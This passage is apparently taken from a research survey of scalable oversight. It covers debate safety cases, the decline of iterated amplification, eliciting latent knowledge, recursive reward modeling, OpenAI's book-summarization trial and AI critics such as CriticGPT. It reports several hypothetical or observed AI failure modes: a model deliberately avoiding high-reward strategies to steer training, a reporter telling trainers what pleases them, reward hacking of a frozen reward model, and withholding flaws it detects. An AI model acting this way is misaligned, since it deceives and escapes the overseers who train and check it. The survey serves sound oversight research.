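- Training actually reaches the good strategies that the theorem says exist. Ordinary training might settle on something worse.
- The model doesn't deliberately avoid strategies that would earn high rewards, in order to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to guarantee this. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed and see whether her reward falls.
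- Human judgments, and any model that imitates them, have little systematic error. Random errors should average out.
- True answers can be defended step by step, and false ones can't. A debater might use one word in two senses in different subclaims, which prover–estimator debate doesn't prevent.
- Most of the relevant questions have stable arguments. The sketch leaves the space for evidence on this point blank.
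- The model stays as honest in use as it was in training. The plan is to keep debating its actions and retraining it.
- A few bad actions can't cause a disaster, and separate runs can't coordinate to accumulate them.

Human error may be the hardest of these problems to deal with. A reader of the 2025 paper imagined judges who always find negative-sounding claims improbable. Alice could word her subclaims so that the judges' answers contradicted each other, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judges or for being inconsistent. Irving answered that such bias could spoil the result even if people examined every branch of the argument. A better protocol might resist some types of bias, but he called the problem a big issue that needed more work.

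Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the wider effort to write safety cases for alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after building it.

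The sketch also applies only where single mistakes are tolerable, because retraining can correct a model only after it has made an error. Buhl and colleagues think single mistakes probably won't be tolerable in the most dangerous superhuman systems.

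## Why work on iterated amplification stopped

Researchers responded to obfuscated arguments by redesigning debate, but they did not redesign iterated amplification. Nobody had refuted the method, and Christiano still called it plausible in late 2021, though by then he was working on something else.

### From leading proposal to open question

In November 2018, Christiano introduced a series of posts on amplification by calling it the most concrete existing framework for aligning powerful machine learning with human interests, though he said it was a research program and not yet a worked-out solution. In May 2020, Hubinger still counted it among the "major contenders".

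Days later, in *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described a kind of knowledge that he expected amplification would never produce. He still thought amplification was by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up, but he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve the whole problem alone. When a reader asked whether he had become more pessimistic, he said he hadn't. He was trying to identify the hard cases, and he suspected other methods would struggle with them too.

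In 2021 a newcomer reading the 2018 series asked whether anyone was still pursuing the method, since most of the posts were old. Christiano replied, probably that November, that it was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though every version so far was unsatisfactory in some respect. He said he had moved on because amplification couldn't reach some knowledge, and because Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments had exposed a limit on the size of the tree of subquestions. He still thought the tree could be arbitrarily large compared with the overseer, but its size now seemed to depend on the models' capability. He had written about some of these problems before 2018 without knowing how much they would force the method to change.

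By September 2024, someone had asked on a forum, *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* The questioner had read course material on scalable oversight that seemed to suggest people had.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

People can train a model to predict what Alice will say next by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may need a detailed picture of what Alice is thinking, but nobody can check its answers to questions about her thoughts.

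Christiano called information inaccessible if people cannot check it directly and a model trained on things they can check would not report it correctly either. For example, you can check what your bank statement shows, but it is harder to check how much money you really have. You can also find out whether an argument convinces people without learning whether it is correct.

A model trained to answer questions whose answers people can't check may fail by working out which answer will most please its trainer and giving that one. If it understands its training well enough, this strategy scores at least as well as answering honestly.

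Amplification was supposed to prevent this by providing an overseer who knows everything the model knows. Barnes told Filan that debate has the same aim. But in amplification, the people and assistants in the tree know only what they can work out from their questions. A neural network gets much of its knowledge from a long search through possible models of the world, guided by a lot of data. That search is far larger than anything the finished network can do while answering a question, and it produces too many intermediate results to store. Christiano saw no way to divide the search among assistants.

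Developers could refuse to use knowledge they can't check, but Christiano thought they would lose too much by doing so. He imagined a company that made every decision by testing its effect on easily measured outcomes. It would use up everything it couldn't measure, until its code was unmaintainable and its customers' goodwill was gone. He feared that people who relied on easily measured outcomes would lose in the same way to AI systems that weren't limited to them.

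### Learning the prior

Christiano's first answer was to keep the powerful search but have it look for knowledge in a form that people can use. He called this "learning the prior", and it later became known as imitative generalization. A "prior" is a person's sense of what is plausible before seeing the data. Barnes, who had worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it using photos of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

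Every husky in a set of labeled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new, unlabeled photos are standing on grass. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky", since this rule fits the labeled photos perfectly. A person would reject the rule at once. Learning the prior puts that judgment into the training:

1. The system searches for written instructions, z, that explain how to label the photos.
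2. It scores each candidate by how plausible people find it and how well it explains the known labels.
3. People use the best instructions to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns from their labels.

With x for a photo and y for its label, the score is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The first term is how plausible a person finds the instructions. The second adds up how likely a person would consider each photo's label if the instructions were right. People couldn't rate every candidate, so models trained to imitate their ratings supply both terms. Suppose the white-pixel rule and "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fit the labeled photos equally well, but people find the dog description a thousand times as plausible. The dog description then scores about 6.9 points higher, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

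Christiano saw the method as continuous with amplification. It rests on very similar assumptions, and he thought HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting people, limited it in basically the same way. It might also need amplification or debate as a component, because instructions for a hard task could be too long to read without help. But the search finds the knowledge, so people only have to judge and use it instead of discovering it by splitting up questions.

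The instructions are also the weak point. Written directions for everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and it is unclear how anyone would follow them to predict how a protein folds. Barnes considered replacing the text with a neural network annotated with what its parts do, such as a neuron that detects dogs' ears. However, a note that mislabeled the snow detector as a husky detector would fit the labeled photos just as well. People would have to catch the error by noticing that the detector fires even when no ears, tail or fluffy coat are visible. Barnes described the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

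### Eliciting latent knowledge

In April 2021, Christiano announced that he was now working full time at a new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). That December, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which directly addresses how to make a model report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

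"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show under a given plan. People rate the predicted video, and the system picks a plan whose video they rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. People would rate that video as highly as one of a real success. But to predict the false image correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

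ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. The direct translator translates the information in the predictor's internal state into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and the training data doesn't include such cases. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

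Amplification was one of the remedies ARC considered. Christiano and colleagues assumed that it, debate and recursive reward modeling would work as well as hoped, giving people honest AI assistants that do science for them and explain the results. People could then correctly label much subtler cases of tampering. But training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than any process that ends in human understanding. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, might take far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. With a similar amount of compute, people with assistants might never understand the trick that fooled the camera. In that case, a reporter that simulates those people would miss the trick too.

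Learning the prior avoids this objection, because the search can find whatever ordinary training finds. But the best model of the world might not contain anything that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People could use it to predict the video and still not know whether the diamond was there.

ARC also considered penalizing complicated reporters, because the human simulator needs a whole model of human thinking and the direct translator needs something more like a dictionary. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favor the wrong reporter, the human simulator.

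ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. It also held a contest for proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, one proposal that earned an honorable mention compares two situations with identical video, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to the diamond, so a difference alone wouldn't prove honesty. In 2026, Anthropic researchers still gave eliciting a model's latent knowledge and scalable oversight as examples of alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

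The problem that remains from iterated amplification is how to oversee a system that knows things its overseer doesn't, without spending much more than a developer who ignores safety. Splitting up tasks is now one possible way to get better training labels.

Amplification also failed Christiano's test for training methods. He would propose a method and look for any plausible story in which it went badly wrong. One such story was enough for him to revise or replace the method, even if it involved far more capable systems than anyone had built. In March 2021 he guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method that passed. Failing this test doesn't mean that amplification wouldn't work on the next few generations of models, and Christiano acknowledged that most researchers care more about whether a method works in practice.

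### Weak results and obfuscated arguments

People outside the work often say it stopped because the experiments failed. The forum questioner said that Ought had become largely inactive because its attempts at factored cognition failed, and that this had made many people pessimistic. This explanation has some support. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, summarized the film-review study and called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

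But brittle results from a small study are a poor reason to abandon a research program. Wei Dai later commented under the update that the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups, but nobody replied. The forum questioner also pointed out that Ought had focused on pieces of work that a person could finish quickly, which amplification doesn't require. Neither of the reasons Christiano gave in 2021 was an experimental result.

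Ought's own motives are harder to establish. The closest thing to an explanation is Stuhlmüller's 2022 remark that it was hard to learn from failed experiments. Building a research assistant like Elicit would have given Ought clearer feedback, because users notice bad answers. That may be why it changed direction, but this is a guess. Ought continued to work on decomposition with language models, but it stopped testing whether groups of people could supervise work that none of them could judge alone.

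Obfuscated arguments are a better-supported explanation, because Christiano himself named the resulting limit on tree size. But debate has the same problem, and researchers kept working on debate. Obfuscation helped push Christiano toward new methods, but by December 2021 he thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even if amplification and debate worked as well as possible.

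### Better models and new employers

Large pretrained language models changed which experiments were possible. In 2018, OpenAI had to test amplification on puzzles, without people. A few years later, researchers could have a model criticize an essay, argue with another model before a judge, or learn from a weaker model's labels, all without a tree of questions. The timing suggests that these experiments drew researchers away from amplification, but Christiano didn't mention them in his answer, and he had begun looking beyond amplification in 2020, before most of them took place.

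Better models should also have helped amplification, since they could split up ordinary questions for the first time, which if anything makes its decline more puzzling. One possible reason is that a critique or a debate can show a benefit after a single round, while amplification's distinctive promise is that people can stay in control over many rounds. Testing that takes repeated training and a lot of human time.

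Work on iterated amplification may also have stopped because few people were involved. According to TIME, Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and left four years later to set up ARC, which did theoretical alignment research. He had invented the method and had been running OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan, 2021). OpenAI had run the main machine-learning experiments on the method, and Ought had turned to Elicit.

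The order of events suggests that the departures from OpenAI did not cause Christiano's own change of mind. He described inaccessible information in June 2020 and developed learning the prior while he was still at OpenAI. His new employer gave him a place to pursue doubts he already had. The departures better explain why nobody else continued the work, although the method was public and anyone with a small computing budget could have repeated the 2018 experiments. Funding is a weaker explanation. Christiano's 2021 answer gave only technical reasons, and any role for money is speculation.

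Christiano's stated reasons for moving on are consistent with the dates. He moved on because he had found cases that amplification couldn't handle, and he wanted a method that would handle all of them. The reasons other researchers didn't take it up are less certain. Most likely, there were few of them to begin with, and they could soon run quicker experiments with language models.

### Amplification under other names

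It is also possible that the work never stopped and only lost its name. Three common practices resemble parts of amplification.

| Practice | What matches | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| People judge each step of a model's solution | Supervision of small pieces | Copies of the model that help the person, and new rounds with better helpers |
| A model trains on its own longer reasoning | A slow process finds better answers, and training passes on the improvement | A person who chooses the subquestions and combines the replies |
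| A model delegates work to subagents | Separate copies handle separate pieces | A person in charge, and often any training on the result |

The best-known example of process supervision is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark the individual steps of a model's solutions to math problems, then trained a reward model on the marks. This is close to what Ought meant by supervising the process. But amplification was meant for work that a person can't judge unaided, whereas people could already judge these steps without help, and the problems had known answers.

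Training on longer reasoning most closely resembles the loop of amplification and distillation. A model that thinks for several minutes can do better than the same model answering at once, and developers can train on the results to improve the next model. Cotra's comparison with AlphaGo Zero fits this practice well, because the successes of such training depend heavily on math and programming problems, where software can check the final answer much as the rules of Go determine the winner. But in Christiano's scheme, trust was supposed to come from a person who approved of how the question was split and how the replies were combined. Training on longer reasoning leaves out that person, so it makes models more capable without providing that reason to trust them.

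The same distinction came up over AutoGPT, a 2023 program that chains together many requests to GPT-4 and gives it memory and internet access. In *Should AutoGPT update us towards researching IDA*, Michaël Trazzi argued that future systems would probably delegate tasks to subagents, and that researchers now had more ways to test amplification. David Reber answered that AutoGPT was evidence that GPT-4 could do many tasks well, but not that human values would be preserved through a series of increasingly strong systems. Charlie Steiner worried that the usual design would in effect train a model to hack itself, and suspected that people arranged in the same way would do so too.

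Delegation and longer reasoning therefore continue the part of amplification that makes systems more capable. There is much less support for the claim that they also continue its method of oversight. Reber sketched an experiment that could test this claim by running amplification with something like AutoGPT and checking whether a measure of alignment holds steady as the system becomes more capable. He was skeptical of his own proposal, partly because he didn't know of any well-rounded measure to use.

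## Recursive reward modeling after DeepMind's 2018 agenda

In iterated amplification, copies of a model help a person produce answers for the next model to learn. In recursive reward modeling, the new model does its task however it can, and earlier models help the person only with judging the result. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed this method at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), about a month after OpenAI released its amplification experiments.

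### The procedure

The method builds on the reward modeling used in RLHF, which Leike and colleagues described as separating what an agent should achieve from how to achieve it. The user needs to know whether an outcome is good, but not which actions led to it.

For some tasks the user can't tell. The work may be too technical, like machine code, or its effects may take years to appear, like those of a new gene in an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues proposed that earlier agents help with such judgments:

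1. The user trains agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps the user evaluate the work of A₂. A reward model learns from these evaluations, and A₂ trains on its scores.
3. A₂ helps the user evaluate A₃, and so on.

An assistant might summarize a large amount of material, supply background information, examine the new agent's internal workings or solve a subproblem the user delegates. In practice, developers might train all the agents together or use copies of one model in different roles.

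The method assumes that a model can learn what a user wants accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the second assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it, but thought that asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier again. Barnes and Christiano described a reason to doubt this two years later, which they called obfuscated arguments: an explanation can contain a mistake that nobody can locate.

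### Judging a novel

Suppose the user wants an agent that writes fantasy novels. Rating each attempt would mean reading a whole book, so the user first trains assistants to summarize a plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so the user can judge how well the assistants do them. The user then rates new novels using the assistants' reports, and the reward model learns from the ratings.

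Suppose a character in a draft novel dies in chapter 4 and reappears without explanation in chapter 30. The user can mark the draft down if an assistant's summary reports this, but may rate it highly if the summary omits the death. The reward model then learns from the mistaken rating, and further training could produce bad novels whose summaries read well.

The assistants also have to cover everything the user cares about. If none of them checks whether the plot is copied from another novel, the reward may not discourage copying. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent propose a list of things to check and another point out what is missing.

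The user does a smaller share of the evaluation with each round. Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which managers evaluate their staff with help from other teams, while the user gives instructions and feedback at every level. Wentworth later used the same comparison to organizations to argue against splitting up problems.

The hope was that trust could extend from each agent to the next, as in a proof by induction. If A₁ is aligned, and each aligned agent helps the user train an aligned successor, then all the agents are aligned. But a successor might magnify its helper's mistakes. Leike and colleagues called this an important open question, and suggested that groups of agents, or agents trained to look for such mistakes, might keep the mistakes from growing.

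### Only the evaluation is split up

Leike and colleagues called their method an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modeling in place of imitation. Readers found the relationship confusing, and Leike said it wasn't obvious to him what wouldn't count as amplification. When a reader gave an example of an agent breaking a task into parts, he clarified that recursive reward modeling decomposes the evaluation of the agent's work, not the task itself.

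The reader's example belonged to a different method, which the 2018 paper calls imitating expert reasoning. To estimate the number of pineapples in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops store them. A model trained by imitation learns to ask such subquestions and combine the answers as the expert would. In recursive reward modeling, the new agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the earlier agent helps the user check it.

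Leike's own example was a plan. Agent A₂ proposes a plan, x, and A₁ names its largest weakness, y. The user decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, and then judges the plan. If φ(x, y) means that plan x survives objection y, the user wants a plan for which

∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

meaning that there is a plan that survives every objection. A₂ wins if its plan survives, and A₁ wins if it doesn't. This is close to debate, although Leike noted that the user's judgments needn't be all or nothing and that the agents needn't communicate in text.

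A single agent judged without help corresponds to the simpler formula ∃x φ(x), where the agent proposes a solution and the user can check it directly. Each further level of agents adds another "there is" or "for every". Leike and colleagues took this to suggest that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. But the analogy requires A₁ to find a fatal objection whenever one exists, and obfuscated arguments can prevent that.

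Leike didn't share other researchers' alarm about obfuscation. While leading alignment work at OpenAI, he said there had never been a good reason to believe that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling would scale indefinitely. He didn't expect obfuscation to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the alignment research tasks he cared about most. He was more interested in whether a smart agent could sneak malicious code past a motivated person with an equally smart assistant.

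An agent judged only on outcomes has an advantage over one trained to imitate experts, because it can find solutions that no expert would have suggested, such as move 37 in a 2016 match played by DeepMind's AlphaGo. But the user learns less about how the agent reached its result. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning aimed for more interpretable and trustworthy agents, but that this approach might not be economically competitive.

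### Challenges and proposed tests

An agent trained to maximize a score may learn to exploit the model that assigns it. The 2018 agenda listed this as one of five challenges and proposed ten partial remedies, some of which are in the table.

| Challenge | What can go wrong | Some proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Users can't afford enough judgments to train an accurate reward model | Existing videos and text, feedback in ordinary language |
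| Feedback distribution | The reward model is unreliable in situations it hasn't seen | Continued feedback during training, estimates of uncertainty |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a loophole that earns a high score for bad work | Continued feedback, agents that search for loopholes |
| Unacceptable outcomes | The agent does serious damage before anyone can correct it | Feedback on hypothetical situations, rules that block certain actions |
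| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent doesn't learn to act on it | Training on difficult inputs, estimates of uncertainty |

Leike and colleagues thought reward hacking might be the approach's greatest weakness. In an Atari experiment they cited, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Continued feedback would let the user notice and correct this, as long as the user could still tell good play from bad.

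The DeepMind team also suggested testing the approach on computer games. Researchers can hide a game's built-in score from the agent, use it to simulate a user's feedback, and then compare the reward model with the true score. Across nine Atari games, the two matched well in some, including Beamrider and Q\*bert, and poorly in others, including Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The team also proposed having an attacker try to provoke misbehavior and having an outside party keep a secret set of tests. It suggested dividing an agent into a planner, whose plans people could read and approve, and a separate part that carries them out.

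These tests can show whether a reward model is accurate and whether an agent follows it, but none directly measures whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next. The agenda therefore included no specific experiment for the most distinctive part of the method.

### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI ran the closest thing to a full trial. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

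A simple program divided each book into roughly 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized 10 to 13 of those summaries at a time. It repeated this at higher levels until one summary covered the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining. At each level, its input also included as many of the preceding summaries as would fit, to provide context from earlier in the story.

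Human labelers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's summaries, as in RLHF. A labeler working above the lowest level saw the model's summaries of the parts instead of the original text, which saved a great deal of time. Reading a book took a labeler more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took over an hour more. Together, these took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

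The project also partly supported the assumption that judging work is easier than producing it. Not counting reading time, labelers took about 4 minutes to write a summary of a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. The largest model produced better book summaries after training on comparisons than after imitation alone.

Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent for it to have seen. Two labelers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. This gave an independent check on the model, whose training did not require labelers to read whole books. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), a 6 was close to the average rating of a human summary. The model's average was well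 below the human one.

Many of its summaries read like lists of events. The most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters or attributed actions to the wrong ones. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, and without the rest of the chapter as input, the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A theme built from many small hints could also be lost if each hint was too minor to include in a summary.

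### What the book experiment tested

In the trial, summaries of whole books received significantly lower ratings than any of the individual summarizing tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors adding up across levels. Less coherent summaries also made supervision worse, since labelers working from them agreed with each other less often.

Labelers had little chance to correct errors in the lower-level summaries, because they had to judge each new summary against the text the model had received, even if that text was itself a faulty summary of the book. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that labelers should ideally treat the lower-level summaries as help and consult the original when something looked wrong, but the model's limited context length and the added complexity ruled this out.

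The experiment also gives little support for supervising at many levels. One version of the model was trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary that combined them. It did about as well on whole books as a version trained at all levels. A later version with more training at all levels got worse, though the researchers couldn't rule out a programming error or bad luck. The model could apply its skill repeatedly, but human feedback above the first round of combining brought no measurable gain.

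This was only partly recursive reward modeling by Leike's distinction, because the program split up the summarizing as well as its evaluation. Wu and colleagues described the work as a form of amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They thought it could also count as recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries were meant to help people judge the higher-level ones. In a cleaner test, one model would read and summarize an entire book, and people would check the result using another model's chapter summaries, but GPT-3 could not read that much text.

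One of the researchers later called the project mainly a first experiment in recursive oversight, and thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated ways of splitting the task. In one such method, if chapter 2 mentions a character without explaining who they are, the model could query a copy that had been given chapter 1.

### From DeepMind to OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike and Christiano managed the book project together. Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling before joining OpenAI in early 2021, according to Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

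OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, stated that the company's main direction for helping people evaluate AI was based on recursive reward modeling. Its examples were the chapter summaries, a model that finds quotes and links on the web for checking facts, and a model that criticizes its own answers. Each helped people with one kind of evaluation, but none included a second round, in which a model trained with such help would assist people in evaluating the next.

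OpenAI warned that an assistant could amplify even its own subtle biases. OpenAI's plan was also less ambitious than the 2018 vision of a chain that continued indefinitely. The company knew of no method that would scale without limit, and wanted to align a system just capable enough to take over most alignment research, with people reviewing its work.

Leike wrote in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the results with model-written criticism had made him much more optimistic about recursive reward modeling. He found them surprisingly strong because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. But for the same reasons, they provide little evidence about whether such criticism would help with work that people can't judge.

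He later guessed that so few experiments had followed because researchers weren't very interested in more toy problems or trials with only human participants, and because language models hadn't been good enough to do much beyond writing critiques. His team had tried a little of this in the early days of GPT-4.

Leike later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and moved to Anthropic in 2024, where he co-leads alignment research. In a talk that July, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024), he said he preferred to think about supervising agents on hard tasks rather than agents smarter than people, though he considered the two roughly equivalent. He says his team at Anthropic works on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization, among other topics, but he does not single out recursive reward modeling.

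### Amplified oversight

DeepMind now uses the broader name "amplified oversight". In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reviewed their team's recent research, and the work they reported in this area was on debate. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to the company's safety research, also lists amplified oversight among the company's teams.

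*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the goal that feedback on an AI system's output should be as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind the output and could reflect on it without limit. The system itself would help people find those reasons. Developers would reduce any question too hard to supervise to questions they hypothesize people can supervise.

Researchers still use AI help to judge AI work, as the 2018 agenda proposed, but the helper no longer has to be an earlier agent trained on a narrower task. In debate, for example, the helper is a copy of the model it checks, so it improves with that model, though both may miss the same flaws.

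### Whether anyone has gone beyond one step

To really test the recursion, researchers would need to use A₁ to help people train A₂, then use A₂ to help people train A₃ on a harder task. They would also need ground truth to check whether the human judgments became more or less accurate from one step to the next.

As of 2026, no laboratory appears to have published such a test. The book experiment came closest, because labelers at its higher levels relied on summaries from a model trained on assisted judgments. But those levels were parts of one task for one model, and additional training at those levels didn't help.

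Other research repeats the training without using language models from earlier rounds to help the evaluator judge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies several rounds of RLHF in which a reward model much larger than the ones being trained supplies the preferences in place of people. The evaluator therefore doesn't become more capable as the language models improve.

Laboratories may have tried more recursive reward modeling than they have published, and they already use models to grade other models in ordinary training. Such grading alone wouldn't show whether people can still catch a helper model's mistakes after several rounds of recursion, a question Leike and colleagues left open in 2018.

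## AI critics and debaters as aids to a weaker judge

Researchers have often tested a single step of AI-assisted evaluation, in which a person or a weaker model judges an answer with the help of another model's critiques, arguments or replies to questions. They have seldom tested a chain of assistants.

### From a critique to a reward

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study of code review at OpenAI, gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". That looks reasonable, and a judge who tries a few ordinary files will see it work. A critic model pointed out that files in a directory with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would also pass the check. The judge might never have thought of this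 but can confirm it in seconds.

The judge then gives the solution a lower rating. Developers can use such ratings directly as rewards, or train a reward model on them as in RLHF. Either way, the critic affects training only through the judge's rating. If the critic invents a flaw and the judge believes it, training penalizes a good solution.

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer with no opponent. Comparing the two shows how much the opponent contributes.

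### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

The simplest assistant is a chatbot that the judge can question. Bowman and colleagues used one in their sandwiching trial. Five people answered exam questions from MMLU, a test set covering many specialist subjects. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and 100 without.

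| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, using the best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants learned to trust the model on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the chat each time so that one reply couldn't influence the next. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up.

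The researchers showed participants the correct answer after every question, which nobody could do in real oversight. Participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average from the first half of the assisted work to the second. The researchers also excluded one person from each group's results, because those two had scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model. Sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model, but excluding these two also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

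More worryingly, the participants were overconfident. On the 84 exam questions where their combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. People who didn't know the subject could accept a false claim that sounded plausible.

### Criticizing summaries

A critic can raise problems that a judge wouldn't think to ask a chatbot about. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to critique summaries of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary gave a medieval kingdom as the setting of a story about a quiet king. The story's last words reveal that the king is Steve from Minecraft, and the critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

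Labelers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Working alone, they found something to criticize in 54% of the model's own summaries. The critiques raised that share to 78% and lowered the average rating they gave from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

That doesn't prove the assisted labelers were more accurate, because they might have accepted bad criticisms. The researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each one. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The writers judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms valid in both conditions, 73% without help and 71% with it. This is better evidence, but assisted labelers still missed more than half the hidden flaws, and the task wasn't very hard for people even without help.

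### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't state

A critic is only useful if it can put what it detects into words. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then choosing between them in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the other, the model criticized both answers, a person judged the criticisms, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious valid criticism. If the model's estimates lead to better choices, the model has information that its critiques leave out.

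For summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and the gap showed no sign of closing with larger models. The same was true of a type of logic puzzle, but on addition and a reading test, the critiques led to better choices.

It also doesn't always mean that a model is leaving out a flaw it has recognized. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might identify a labeler's writing style and estimate the summary's quality from how well that labeler usually performs. The model could then correctly judge the summary to be bad without finding a flaw in it. ARC had described the general problem six months earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, and Saunders and colleagues provided a way to measure a small part of it.

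### CriticGPT and invented problems

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. OpenAI asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the edited code. OpenAI used RLHF on these ratings to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that writes critiques.

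The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to check for. When the researchers trained a critic only on unedited code, it did much worse. They suspected this was because raters agreed less about a critique when they didn't know what it should have found.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone, who took about 50 minutes per program. On ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, not the best available. Many wrote short reviews, and some didn't know the programming libraries involved.

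Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. A long list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To adjust the balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticized.

A larger λ favors longer critiques, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which value would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors alone, with fewer invented problems than CriticGPT alone. The contractors helped mainly by deleting comments, and less often added new ones.

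The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor disagreed as strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. This comparison probably makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the first group included only answers in which it had reported a problem, and a confident critique can sway a reviewer even when it is wrong.

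### Arguments that didn't help readers

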